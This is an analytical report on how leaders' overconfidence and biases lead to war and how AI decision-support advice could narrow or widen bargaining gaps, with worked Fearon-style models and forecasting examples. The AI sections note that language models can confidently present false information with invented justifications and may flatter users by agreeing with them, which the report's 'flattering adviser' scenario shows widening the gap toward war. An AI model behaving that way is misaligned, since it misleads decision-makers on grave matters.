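# AI decision support, overconfidence and bias in decisions to go to war

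## The human errors behind war and the arrival of AI advice

Governments considering war have to estimate how strong the enemy is, how long the fighting would last, what it would cost, and whether the other side would back down first. Leaders have often got these estimates badly wrong, and a common mistake is to expect a quick and cheap victory. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have studied the reasons for decades. In the 2020s, governments began to get estimates from artificial intelligence (AI) software as well as from generals, intelligence analysts and diplomats. The software summarises reports, forecasts an adversary's moves and compares plans. Research on AI advice in decisions to go to war therefore draws both on the older work on human misjudgement and on newer studies of how people use advice from machines.

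### Overestimation, overprecision and calibration

In everyday speech, "overconfidence" covers several different mistakes, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates. Overestimation is rating one's own ability or chance of success higher than the facts warrant. Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to other people. Overprecision is being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants, whether the estimate is high or low. Calibration, a related term, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

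Suppose a general staff plans ten offensives and gives each an 80% chance of success. If eight succeed, the staff is well calibrated. If only five succeed, it is poorly calibrated and has overestimated its army's chances. Now suppose the staff is also 90% sure that each offensive will last between four and six weeks. About nine of the ten should fall in that range. If only four do, while three end sooner and three last longer, the staff was overprecise. Its range was far too narrow, but the misses fell equally on both sides, so they don't show optimism about time. Correcting one of these errors need not correct the other, because a leader who lowers his estimate of success may still be much too sure of the new figure.

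A single battle isn't enough to tell which kind of staff this is, since a general who gave himself a 70% chance of winning and lost may just have been unlucky. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, avoided this problem by collecting many judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and all were attending one of four advanced military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Of the officials, 96% would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

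These are errors of overprecision. The officials missed by 33 percentage points when they were confident that a statement was true and by 22 when they were confident that it was false, so they were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. A planner can too easily believe both "our plan will work" and "the enemy is about to strike." Friedman suggests that the same tendency may contribute to both rivals' optimism before a war and the exaggeration of threats. This is a conjecture, since most of his questions concerned facts about the world rather than the prospects of the official's own side.

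Quick survey answers are also a poor guide to what an intelligence agency produces when it takes its time. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that covered the Middle East, which were, if anything, too cautious. Nicholas Miller's study of 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation showed overconfidence at first and improvement later. So an agency's written assessments may be decent even when their intended readers have bad intuitions. Friedman's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had gone.

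### The psychological errors that scholars blame for war

Opponents rarely fight unless each thinks it can win, and one of them must be wrong. Two states that agreed on their relative strength could in principle settle on terms that reflected it and avoid the losses of war. The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* that states fail to do this because of biases that psychologists call positive illusions: people overestimate their own virtue, their control over events, and how well the future will go.

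In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon collected much of the laboratory evidence. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In another, founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when the true rate was about a third. Governments can make the same error about war. If one government puts its chance of victory at 70% and its rival puts its own at 60%, the two add up to 130%, so at least one of them is overestimating its chances.

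In 2006 Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment. They paid people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, to each run a fictional country in a war game, and promised bonuses for winning. Before playing, the participants ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. No single strategy guaranteed a win. Players generally expected to do better than they did, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. Both tendencies were stronger among men.

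This is suggestive, but it falls well short of demonstrating anything about real wars. The players had no intelligence service or cabinet, and nobody died. The design also leaves open whether confidence led to attacks or whether aggressive people tend to be confident. Moore and Healy also found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they will do but believe that others will do better. On easy tasks they do the opposite, underestimating how well they will do but believing they will do better than others. War is surely difficult, and its outcome depends on how the two sides compare, so this finding does not straightforwardly predict that both sides will expect to win. But the effect may depend on how difficult a leader expects the war to be. A leader who expects an easy invasion would then be the one likely to overestimate his advantage over his opponent.

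Overconfidence may also persist because it sometimes works. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson and colleagues (2011) used a computer simulation of competing states and found that overconfidence could bring an advantage in war. A confident leader can win over wavering allies or bluff an enemy into backing down. People who have risen to power by being bold then have good reason, from their own experience, to trust boldness.

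Positive illusions are one of the biases Kahneman and Renshon list. They argue that most of the biases psychologists have documented push people towards suspicion, hostility and a reluctance to settle, and they call these biases hawkish. If a leader hears a hawk and a dove argue, these biases tend to make the hawk's case more persuasive than it deserves to be.

| Bias | What people do | Effect in a dispute between states |
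|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrate their abilities, their control and their future | Each side expects to win, or overrates its bargaining position |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain others' acts by character and neglect circumstances | A rival's hostile act looks like proof of a hostile nature |
| Illusion of transparency | Overrate how plainly others can read their intentions | A government fails to see that its own moves look threatening |
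| Endowment effect and loss aversion | Value what they hold above what they could get for it | Fair exchanges of concessions look like bad bargains |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to escape a sure loss | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treat an outcome that rests on an assumption as certain | Leaders refuse concessions that might help the rival in some later war |
| Reactive devaluation | Mark down an offer because an adversary made it | Workable settlements fail |

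The attribution error has perhaps the longest experimental record. In a classic study, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. Even when readers knew that a writer had to argue an assigned side, they took the essay as a sign of the writer's own opinion. Thinking harder does not necessarily help. In a later experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them and more confident in those suspicions.

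It is debatable whether the list leans towards war. *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reported the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves show these biases just as often, taking docility at face value as hawks do hostility. Kahneman and Renshon partly concede the point with their own example of the 1930s, when European politicians excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles and would have done better to blame his character. They also admit that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in a particular decision, and they offer the list as hypotheses for historians to check. In an interview with Hodder (2007), for *Willing to War*, Renshon went further and said that he and Kahneman did not regard biases as the main explanation for decisions to go to war. Beliefs, ideology and material constraints also matter a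 great deal.

McDermott (2026) gives a more recent list in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*. She writes mainly about nuclear deterrence and personalist leaders, meaning rulers whom few institutions can restrain. Her four biases are overconfidence, the planning fallacy, the illusion of validity and the prominence effect. The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own projects to take less time and money than similar projects have taken before. In her example, Vladimir Putin expected the invasion of Ukraine to be over in three days, but it was about to enter its fourth year when she wrote. People make this mistake less when they predict how long someone else will take, apparently because they then look at past cases rather than intentions.

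The illusion of validity is trusting a prediction too much because the data behind it make a good story. In one study, people judged a nuclear war that followed a clash between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, though a specific kind of war can't be more likely than all kinds combined. The prominence effect comes from the need to justify a choice. National security outranks other values so reliably that a leader who can describe a war as protecting his own people may stop weighing the harm it does to everyone else.

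### What groups and agencies add

No leader decides alone, but groups of advisers often introduce their own errors instead of correcting those of individuals. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over testing their plans. Advisers also keep bad news to themselves, out of ambition or fear. McDermott thinks this is worst under personalist rulers, who choose their staff for loyalty and may punish dissent with worse than dismissal. Milder forms of these problems occur in democracies. In 1980, when President Jimmy Carter was considering a mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, kept opposing it. Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend.

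Scholars of bureaucratic politics have long argued that the advice of officials in the armed services and ministries follows from the offices they hold. An air force that assesses whether bombing will work is assessing its own plans and, to some extent, its own budget. It can reach too favourable an answer without lying, by choosing from several reasonable assumptions the ones that suit it.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on whether groups correct reactive devaluation, risk seeking in the face of losses, and the intentionality bias (a readiness to read harm as deliberate). Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. It made no significant difference whether a group had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups showed about as much bias as homogeneous ones, with slightly more risk of disagreement. These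 results suggest that deliberation does not fix the problem, but they also fail to support the view, mentioned by Johnson and colleagues in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, that organisations and states make individual biases worse. However, the experiments did not test overestimation of military strength, and the groups in them had no service budgets to defend or careers to protect.

### What AI decision support does

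A decision-support system is software that supplies analysis, forecasts or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. Military staffs have long used such software. Newer systems rely on machine learning, finding patterns in large sets of past data and applying them to new cases. Some do one narrow job, such as estimating the chance of an attack in a given district next week. Others use a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. An officer can ask the same model to summarize a thousand intelligence reports, suggest how an enemy might respond to a blockade, and list the advantages of three courses of action.

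Users can check the results of some of these tasks much more easily than others. An analyst can compare a summary with the original reports, but can't check a forecast of an enemy's choices until the enemy acts. In its advice to military commanders, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, because good models and direct observations of human behaviour are lacking. Some uncertainty remains about a question such as "What will the enemy do?" however much data a commander has. CSET also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. This is worrying in light of McDermott's list, because people already trust a prediction too much when it comes with a coherent story, and a language model can produce one for almost any prediction.

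McDermott expects AI to magnify human biases because models learn from human material. Her evidence is the sexist content that some systems have produced, which is very different from an estimate of how many weeks a campaign will take. The inference is plausible, but it needs evidence from military judgements.

### From the battlefield to the decision for war

Most public argument about military AI concerns weapons that select their own targets, or systems that recommend targets to officers, such as those Israel used in Gaza. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, ask scholars to look at the earlier moment when a government decides whether to fight, a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". That decision falls under different law, because the United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force, while international humanitarian law governs how armies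 fight.

Erskine and Miller identify two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. In the first, an automated defence starts the fighting itself, for instance when it responds to a cyberattack or when two sides' underwater drones run into each other. In the second, a decision-support system informs leaders, who still make the choice. Human overconfidence matters most directly in the second, because a person decides whether to believe the machine's estimate before acting.

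Targeting also offers more chances to learn from mistakes than decisions to go to war do. A targeting system makes many recommendations, and its operators can in principle find out fairly soon which were wrong, whereas wars are rare and no two are much alike. McDermott similarly argues that weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they forecast often and learn the result at once, while leaders in a nuclear crisis have no such practice or feedback.

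The two uses overlap more in practice than the law suggests. Software that a military buys to plan operations will also yield some estimate of how well an operation would go, and a president will want that estimate before ordering one. Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions on force, because it is used to collect and analyse intelligence. They also cite reports of contractors who worked with American special forces on predicting acts of aggression, and of an American tool for predicting Taliban attacks.

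Language-model companies moved into defence work soon afterwards. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with the data-analysis firm Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to similar users that month, and its partner Scale AI built a military version that it advertised for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril, mainly on air defence, and promised faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. Earlier that year OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses but kept a ban on weapons development. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge against weapons work.

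All this is good evidence that companies are supplying AI tools to governments, but weaker evidence that officials use them to decide on war, because a company's announcement describes what it hopes officials will do with a product. Erskine and Miller call direct contributions by AI to the decision for war "imminent and inevitable". They infer this from the tools' usefulness and states' fear of falling behind, not from a case in which a cabinet consulted one. The 2026 Iran war came after these agreements, so researchers could look for such a case there.

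The effect of AI advice depends on how leaders treat it as well as whether they receive it. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through a simulated nuclear crisis three times: once without disruptive technology, once with AI-made misinformation and cyber disruption, and once with added AI warnings at points where bias might enter. Participants said that the AI sometimes reinforced premature certainty and sometimes exposed an assumption nobody had noticed. They tended to trust it when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it did not. These are participants' reflections from one workshop, and nobody measured the size of the effect. If the pattern holds in governments, the value of AI advice will depend on the model's accuracy,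 who asks it, what they already believe and who else sees the answer. It is unclear whether the advice would pass leaders' existing errors on to the decision, enlarge them or correct them.

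## How overconfidence can cause war without private information

A leader who overestimates his army may still prefer a good settlement to a fight, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. How large the error must be before no offer would satisfy him depends on the losses the war would cause, and a simple model from political science gives the exact threshold. A small addition to the model shows when an AI adviser would help prevent a war and when it would help cause one.

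### Why two states nearly always have a deal they prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when they know beforehand that war will be costly for both. If they could foresee the result, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the costs. In his model, states A and B dispute a territory. A settlement gives A a share x, between 0 and 1, and B the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War also has a cost for each state, cA and cB, measured as a fraction of the territory's value to that state. A state that values the territory highly therefore has a low cost in this sense, even if it expects to lose many soldiers.

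A can expect p − cA from a war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement in which A's share is between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

Fearon illustrates this with two players who have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, they can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

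A stronger army raises p and moves the whole range in A's favour, but it doesn't make the range disappear. More generally, power in this approach affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war, according to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025).

The model assumes that states don't like gambling with their territory and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Some disputes look indivisible, such as the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. But governments can often offer money or concessions on other matters. President William McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. When governments fail to find such compromises, Fearon thinks domestic politics is a more likely reason than the nature of the issue.

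### How overestimation removes the deal

Suppose both players in the money example are certain of winning. Each then values the fight at $80 and will accept nothing less, but $100 can't be divided into two shares of $80. Fearon notes that less extreme optimism also shrinks the range, and may eliminate it, whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.

To find the point at which the range disappears, let A overrate its chance of winning by eA and let B overrate its own by eB. A believes that it will win with probability p + eA, so it demands a share of at least p + eA − cA. B believes that A will win with probability only p − eB, so it will concede at most p − eB + cB. A settlement exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

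p + eA − cA ≤ p − eB + cB

This simplifies to eA + eB ≤ cA + cB. No settlement remains once the two errors together exceed the two costs together.

If states A and B are evenly matched (p = 0.5), war would cost each of them 0.1, and both judge the odds correctly, they can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. But suppose A overrates its chances by 0.15 and B by 0.10. A then thinks it has a 65% chance of winning and won't accept less than 0.55, while B thinks it has a 60% chance and won't let A have more than 0.50. No share satisfies both, so wherever the border now runs, at least one of them would rather fight than accept it.

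Since p drops out of the condition, the same rule applies to unequal opponents. Only the total error matters, so one side's overconfidence can be enough to cause war. If A overrated its chances by 0.25 and B judged them correctly, B could work out a fair division, but A would reject any offer B was willing to make. A rival's pessimism can also offset a leader's optimism.

Underestimating the costs of war has the same effect. If A and B each expected to lose 0.05 instead of 0.1, overestimates of their chances of winning that added up to just over 0.1 would be enough to rule out a settlement. A leader who expects to win quickly and at little cost is often both overestimating the chance of winning and underestimating the costs.

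### What an AI adviser would change

Fearon's model has no advisers. The extension to AI advice here is this report's own reasoning and uses invented numbers, so it can show which quantities matter but not how large they are in any real government.

Suppose each side consults a decision-support system that reports the true probability of 0.5. If each side then gives the system's figure a weight of w and its own estimate a weight of 1 − w, its error shrinks from e to (1 − w)e. The total error shrinks from 0.25 to 0.25(1 − w), which equals the total cost of the war, 0.20, when w is 0.2. At that weight there is only one division, 0.52 for A, that neither side would fight to change. At higher weights there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

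| Advice | A's estimate of its own chances | B's estimate of its own chances | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and both judge correctly | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Range of 0.20 |
| None, and both overrate themselves | 65% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.50 | Gap of 0.05 |
| Unbiased, 20% weight | 62% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.52 | One possible settlement |
| Unbiased, 50% weight | 57.5% | 55% | 0.475 | 0.55 | Range of 0.075 |
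| Flattering, 50% weight | 70% | 65% | 0.60 | 0.45 | Gap of 0.15 |

In the last row, the system gives A a 75% estimate of A's chances and gives B a 70% estimate of B's. Each estimate is ten points higher than that side's earlier belief, and the gap between their demands triples.

Correcting only one side can be enough to make a settlement possible again. If only A consulted the unbiased system, A would have to give it a weight of at least one third. If only B consulted it, B would have to give it a weight of at least one half, because B's error was smaller to begin with.

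The adviser can help even if it also overrates each client's chances, as long as its errors are smaller than the leaders'. If its errors added up to 0.10, for example, leaders who gave it enough weight could reach a settlement. If they added up to 0.22, it would narrow the gap but could never close it. If they exceeded 0.25, every increase in the leaders' trust would widen the gap. Whether governments should trust such a system more depends on how its errors compare with their own.

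Overprecision affects w in the model because a leader who is too sure of his own estimate gives too little weight to anyone else's. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice against their own judgement. This would reduce the danger from reckless advice, but it would also limit the benefit of good advice. If the unbiased system's estimate gets a weight of only 10%, the total error is 0.225, and A and B still have no settlement.

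The weight leaders give an AI's advice may also depend on its content. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop tended to trust an AI when it agreed with them. If leaders do the same, a system that is too optimistic half the time and too pessimistic the other half will still increase overestimation on balance, because overconfident leaders will mostly listen to the optimistic advice.

AI could also increase the errors without giving any advice. In The Insider, Jacquelyn Schneider suggests that the greatest danger of an emerging technology may be that states come to believe it has shifted the balance of power in their favour. A government that overrates its AI-guided weapons has a larger e, regardless of how its analysts make forecasts.

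### Why sharing secrets would not be enough

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may be emotionally committed to a belief, such as that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. By Fearon's strict definition of rationality, only private information can make rational leaders disagree, because perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate.

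But private information doesn't explain war by itself. If secrets keep two sides from a settlement, both would gain by revealing them. Fearon argues that they also have reasons to mislead each other. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, while a strong one may hide its plans so that its enemy can't prepare.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, for example, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew better than any European government how much its own army had improved. The Tsar's government expected Japan to back down and refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could hardly correct this mistake by explaining how it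 intended to win.

Even an honest warning may fail, because the other side knows that a bluffing state would say the same thing. In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

The overconfidence in the worked example differs from private information because it can persist even if A and B open all their files to each other. Fearon says that this disclosure would produce an agreed military estimate, but only "absent bounded rationality", that is, only if neither side's reasoning is limited or faulty. If both sides' generals look at the same list of aircraft and each side still thinks its own pilots will prevail, eA and eB remain as large as before, because the error is in how they judge facts they already share.

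Secrecy and misjudgement therefore call for different remedies. To overcome secrecy, a state has to make its claims believable, usually by doing something that a bluffing state would be unwilling to do. Misjudgement calls for better analysis, which an AI adviser might supply even without secret intelligence. But the adviser might also add to the secrecy, because a forecast that draws on classified data is itself private information, and a government could boast of a favourable forecast or invent one.

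Correct estimates of strength would not end war. Fearon shows that two states can agree completely on each side's chance of winning and still fight if one is unsure how much the other is willing to suffer and so demands too much. They can also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes.

### Whether rational leaders can both expect to win

Mutual optimism is the idea that wars begin because both sides expect to do well out of them. Critics have questioned whether this explanation makes sense even when the optimism comes from private information. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that rational opponents would abandon this optimism after thinking it through, and they use a dice game to explain why.

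Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then decide whether to bet on who has the higher number. The bet takes place only if both agree, and each pays a small fee if it does. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and won't bet on a 3 or lower. If he agrees to bet, his roll is at least 4, and Alice's 4 can't win. So neither bets on a 4. But then a 5 would face only a 5 or a 6, so neither bets on a 5. That leaves a 6 against a 6, which is a tie, and neither wants to pay a fee for a tie, so they never bet.

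A government should infer from a rival's readiness to fight that the rival has seen something encouraging. Fey and Ramsay prove that war from mutual optimism is impossible under certain conditions. Both sides must have a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any private information. Either side must also be able to prevent war by choosing a settlement. Averaged over all the situations in which they would fight, each side must then expect its chance of winning to be at least its share in a settlement plus its cost of war. Because the sides have a common prior, these average chances sum to 1. Their shares in a settlement also sum to 1, so 1 would have to be at least 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

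Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that governments usually can't impose peace on an opponent who prefers to fight. In their model, a state that is happy with the present border makes an offer to a challenger, who accepts it or goes to war. The challenger knows whether it is strong or weak, but the other state doesn't. Suppose a strong challenger would win 75% of the time and a weak one 25%, and war would do each side damage worth 10% of the disputed territory. Either kind of challenger would then accept an offer of 65% of the territory, but only a weak one would accept 15%.

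If the first state thinks the two kinds of challenger are equally likely, the generous offer leaves it with 0.35. The low offer leaves it with 0.85 if the challenger is weak and a war worth 0.15 if the challenger is strong, an average of 0.50. It therefore makes the low offer, and would do so unless it put the chance of a strong challenger above about 71%. War follows exactly when the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the challenger is strong, even though neither state has reasoned badly.

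Fey and Ramsay objected to models of this kind. After the challenger refuses, the first state knows that it faces a strong opponent and would like to make a better offer, but the model's rules don't let it. They argue that if there were a hotline between the capitals, one side would always call. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if a state could always stop a war by continuing to talk, it would never have to concede anything, and the challenger would be stuck with a border it would rather fight to change. Their answer seems right about real crises, where an attacker doesn't need permission to start a war, but it doesn't show that mutual optimism is always the cause of war. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) shows that when either side can start a war, either war or mutual optimism can occur without the other.

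This dispute is about leaders who learn properly from what their rivals do. Slantchev and Tarar point out that a leader who isn't rational in this way may think his opponent can't see the truth, in which case he learns nothing from her willingness to fight. The dice argument doesn't apply to overconfidence of that sort, but it does apply to some milder biases. Fey and Ramsay prove that leaders who merely ignore certain bad news, or fail to draw conclusions from silence, still would not fight from mutual optimism under the proof's other conditions. The proof fails if the two sides have different priors, or if they make an error in handling information that Fey and Ramsay show is mathematically equivalent to having different priors.

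Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled two states that bargain while they fight and that start with differing priors, meaning different beliefs about who would eventually win. The model predicts that later disputes are less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that differing priors explain too little. They thought that saying nations fight because they began with different beliefs is much like saying they fight because they like to. They also argued that if the beliefs came from education, culture or experience, those are just more private information. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war.

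Fey and Ramsay are right that differing priors need an explanation, and the psychology of overconfidence offers one. If people tend to overrate whichever side they are on, A and B will start with different beliefs even if they have the same information.

### Would two rivals using the same model agree?

A and B might not reach the same estimate even if both consulted the same AI system. In the worked example, though, a shared figure would help even if it were wrong. Suppose the system gave both governments a figure of 70% for A's chance of winning, when the true chance was 50%. If both believed it entirely, they could settle on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8. B would get less than it deserved, but the two would not go to war over the odds. If they believed it only in part, the same 20% weight would be enough to close the gap, because the gap comes from the disagreement between the two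 sides, not from their distance from the truth.

However, governments that use the same model could still receive different figures, because each would give the model its own secret files and ask its own questions. A model's tendency to agree with its user could make the answers differ even more. Each government might also distrust the company that made the model, or the country it came from, and so give the model's answers little weight.

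Governments that receive identical answers might still disagree. Fey and Ramsay's 2005 comment gives an example with two governments, A and B, and six equally likely possibilities. A would win a war under the first two, and the second is true. A's intelligence has narrowed the possibilities to the second, fifth and sixth, while B's has narrowed them to the second, third and fifth, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Both then learn that the third possibility is false. A had already excluded it and stays at one in three, but B moves to one in two. Learning the same fact has made two perfectly rational governments disagree, even though they started with a common prior. An AI system that gave both governments an accurate report could create the same kind of disagreement.

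In this example the disagreement makes war less likely, since B now thinks more highly of A's chances than A does. With other secrets it could make war more likely. Rational governments with a common prior would have to agree if their final estimates were common knowledge, meaning that both knew them, both knew that the other knew them, and so on. But a government could run the model many times and publish only the most favourable result, and its rival would know that it could. The published result would then have the same credibility problem as Russia's warnings in 1914.

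### Why RAND researchers think a major war is unlikely

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn that decision-support tools could give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice and so raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. The other five pathways to war they describe are shifts in the balance of power, preventive attacks on a rival that is gaining an advantage, lower costs of aggression, social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, and accidents involving military AI. Lower costs also make misjudgement more dangerous, because they narrow the bargaining range, so a smaller error can lead to war.

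The four conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit the risk further.

Of these reasons, nuclear deterrence fits the bargaining model best. The two errors cannot add up to more than 1, because neither side can rate its chance of victory above 1. So if the combined costs of a war are at least as great as everything at stake, overestimating the chance of victory cannot eliminate the bargaining range. This protection weakens if a leader convinces himself that the war will stay conventional, because he will then expect much lower costs.

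Human oversight is less reassuring because, although it may catch an accident, a leader who already believes in an easy victory is unlikely to notice that an estimate is too favourable. The conclusion also concerns major wars, and much of the support for it doesn't apply to smaller ones. A powerful state that attacks a weak state with no nuclear weapons may expect to lose very little. Unless the weaker state expects to lose a great deal, a fairly small error about the odds of winning can then rule out a settlement.

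## How models forecast war and where the forecasts break down

In the bargaining model, the unbiased adviser knew the true odds. Real systems have to estimate them from past cases. A government in a crisis needs three forecasts: whether war will start, who would win it, and how long it would last and with what losses in lives and money. Getting one right doesn't guarantee getting the others right. In early 2022, American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but senior American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

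### How to score a forecast

Herodotus tells of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should attack the Persians. The oracle answered that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story because commanders now look to software for the same foresight. The oracle's answer was worthless as a forecast because it would have been right whoever won. A forecast can be scored only if it names an event, a deadline and a probability.

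The most common score for such forecasts is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages the result over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A general who gives a 70% chance of victory scores 0.09 if he wins and 0.49 if he loses. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely victories from likely defeats. A forecaster who gives every war the same average chance of victory may be perfectly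 calibrated but of no use to anyone deciding on a particular war.

### Whether war will start

A typical model of war onset has one row of data for each pair of countries in each year. The row includes whether the two share a border, how far apart their capitals are, how strong each is and how long they have been at peace. The last column records whether a war or a lesser armed confrontation began. Software then looks for the weights, or the sequence of yes-or-no splits, that would have given the most accurate probabilities for past years. Researchers test the result on years they left out of the fitting.

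Because wars are rare in the data, even a very good model can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 country-pair years contain the start of a war, and a model catches 90% of the wars and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the peaceful cases. It gives 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

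Scores can conceal this. A forecaster who never predicts war is right 99.9% of the time on these data, while the alarm model is right 99.0% of the time. The Brier score is only a little more informative, and much depends on how the model states its alarms:

| What the forecaster reports | Wars flagged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every pair of countries | 0 of 10 | 0.00100 |
| 8% when the alarm sounds, 0.01% otherwise | 9 of 10 | 0.00093 |
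| 100% when the alarm sounds, 0% otherwise | 9 of 10 | 0.01009 |

The model that flags nine wars out of ten scores only about 7% better than a forecaster who always gives the same very low probability, even when it assigns each alarm the correct probability of war. If it instead treats every alarm as certain, its score becomes more than ten times worse, because about a hundred low-probability warnings become confident predictions of wars that don't happen.

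Political scientists have long known about this problem. King and Zeng (2001), in *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, describe datasets in which peaceful cases outnumber wars by dozens or even thousands to one. They found that standard methods such as logistic regression could underestimate the probability of rare events, and they offered corrections. They also thought that researchers who feared having too few wars were wasting effort by collecting enormous numbers of peaceful cases, with few and poorly measured facts about each. They recommended keeping every war, sampling a small fraction of the peaceful cases, correcting for the sampling, and spending the time saved on better measurement. This improves the estimates, but the 8% in the example follows from the rarity of war, which better methods can't change.

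Leaders ask for forecasts during crises, when war is much more likely than it is between two random countries. According to an IGCC essay on conflict prediction, about 70% of grave crises and 37% of lesser ones led to conflict. At these base rates, false alarms are no longer the main difficulty, but the 90% and 1% in the example would not hold in a crisis. It is much harder to tell which states with armies massed at the border will go to war than to tell such states from Portugal and Peru.

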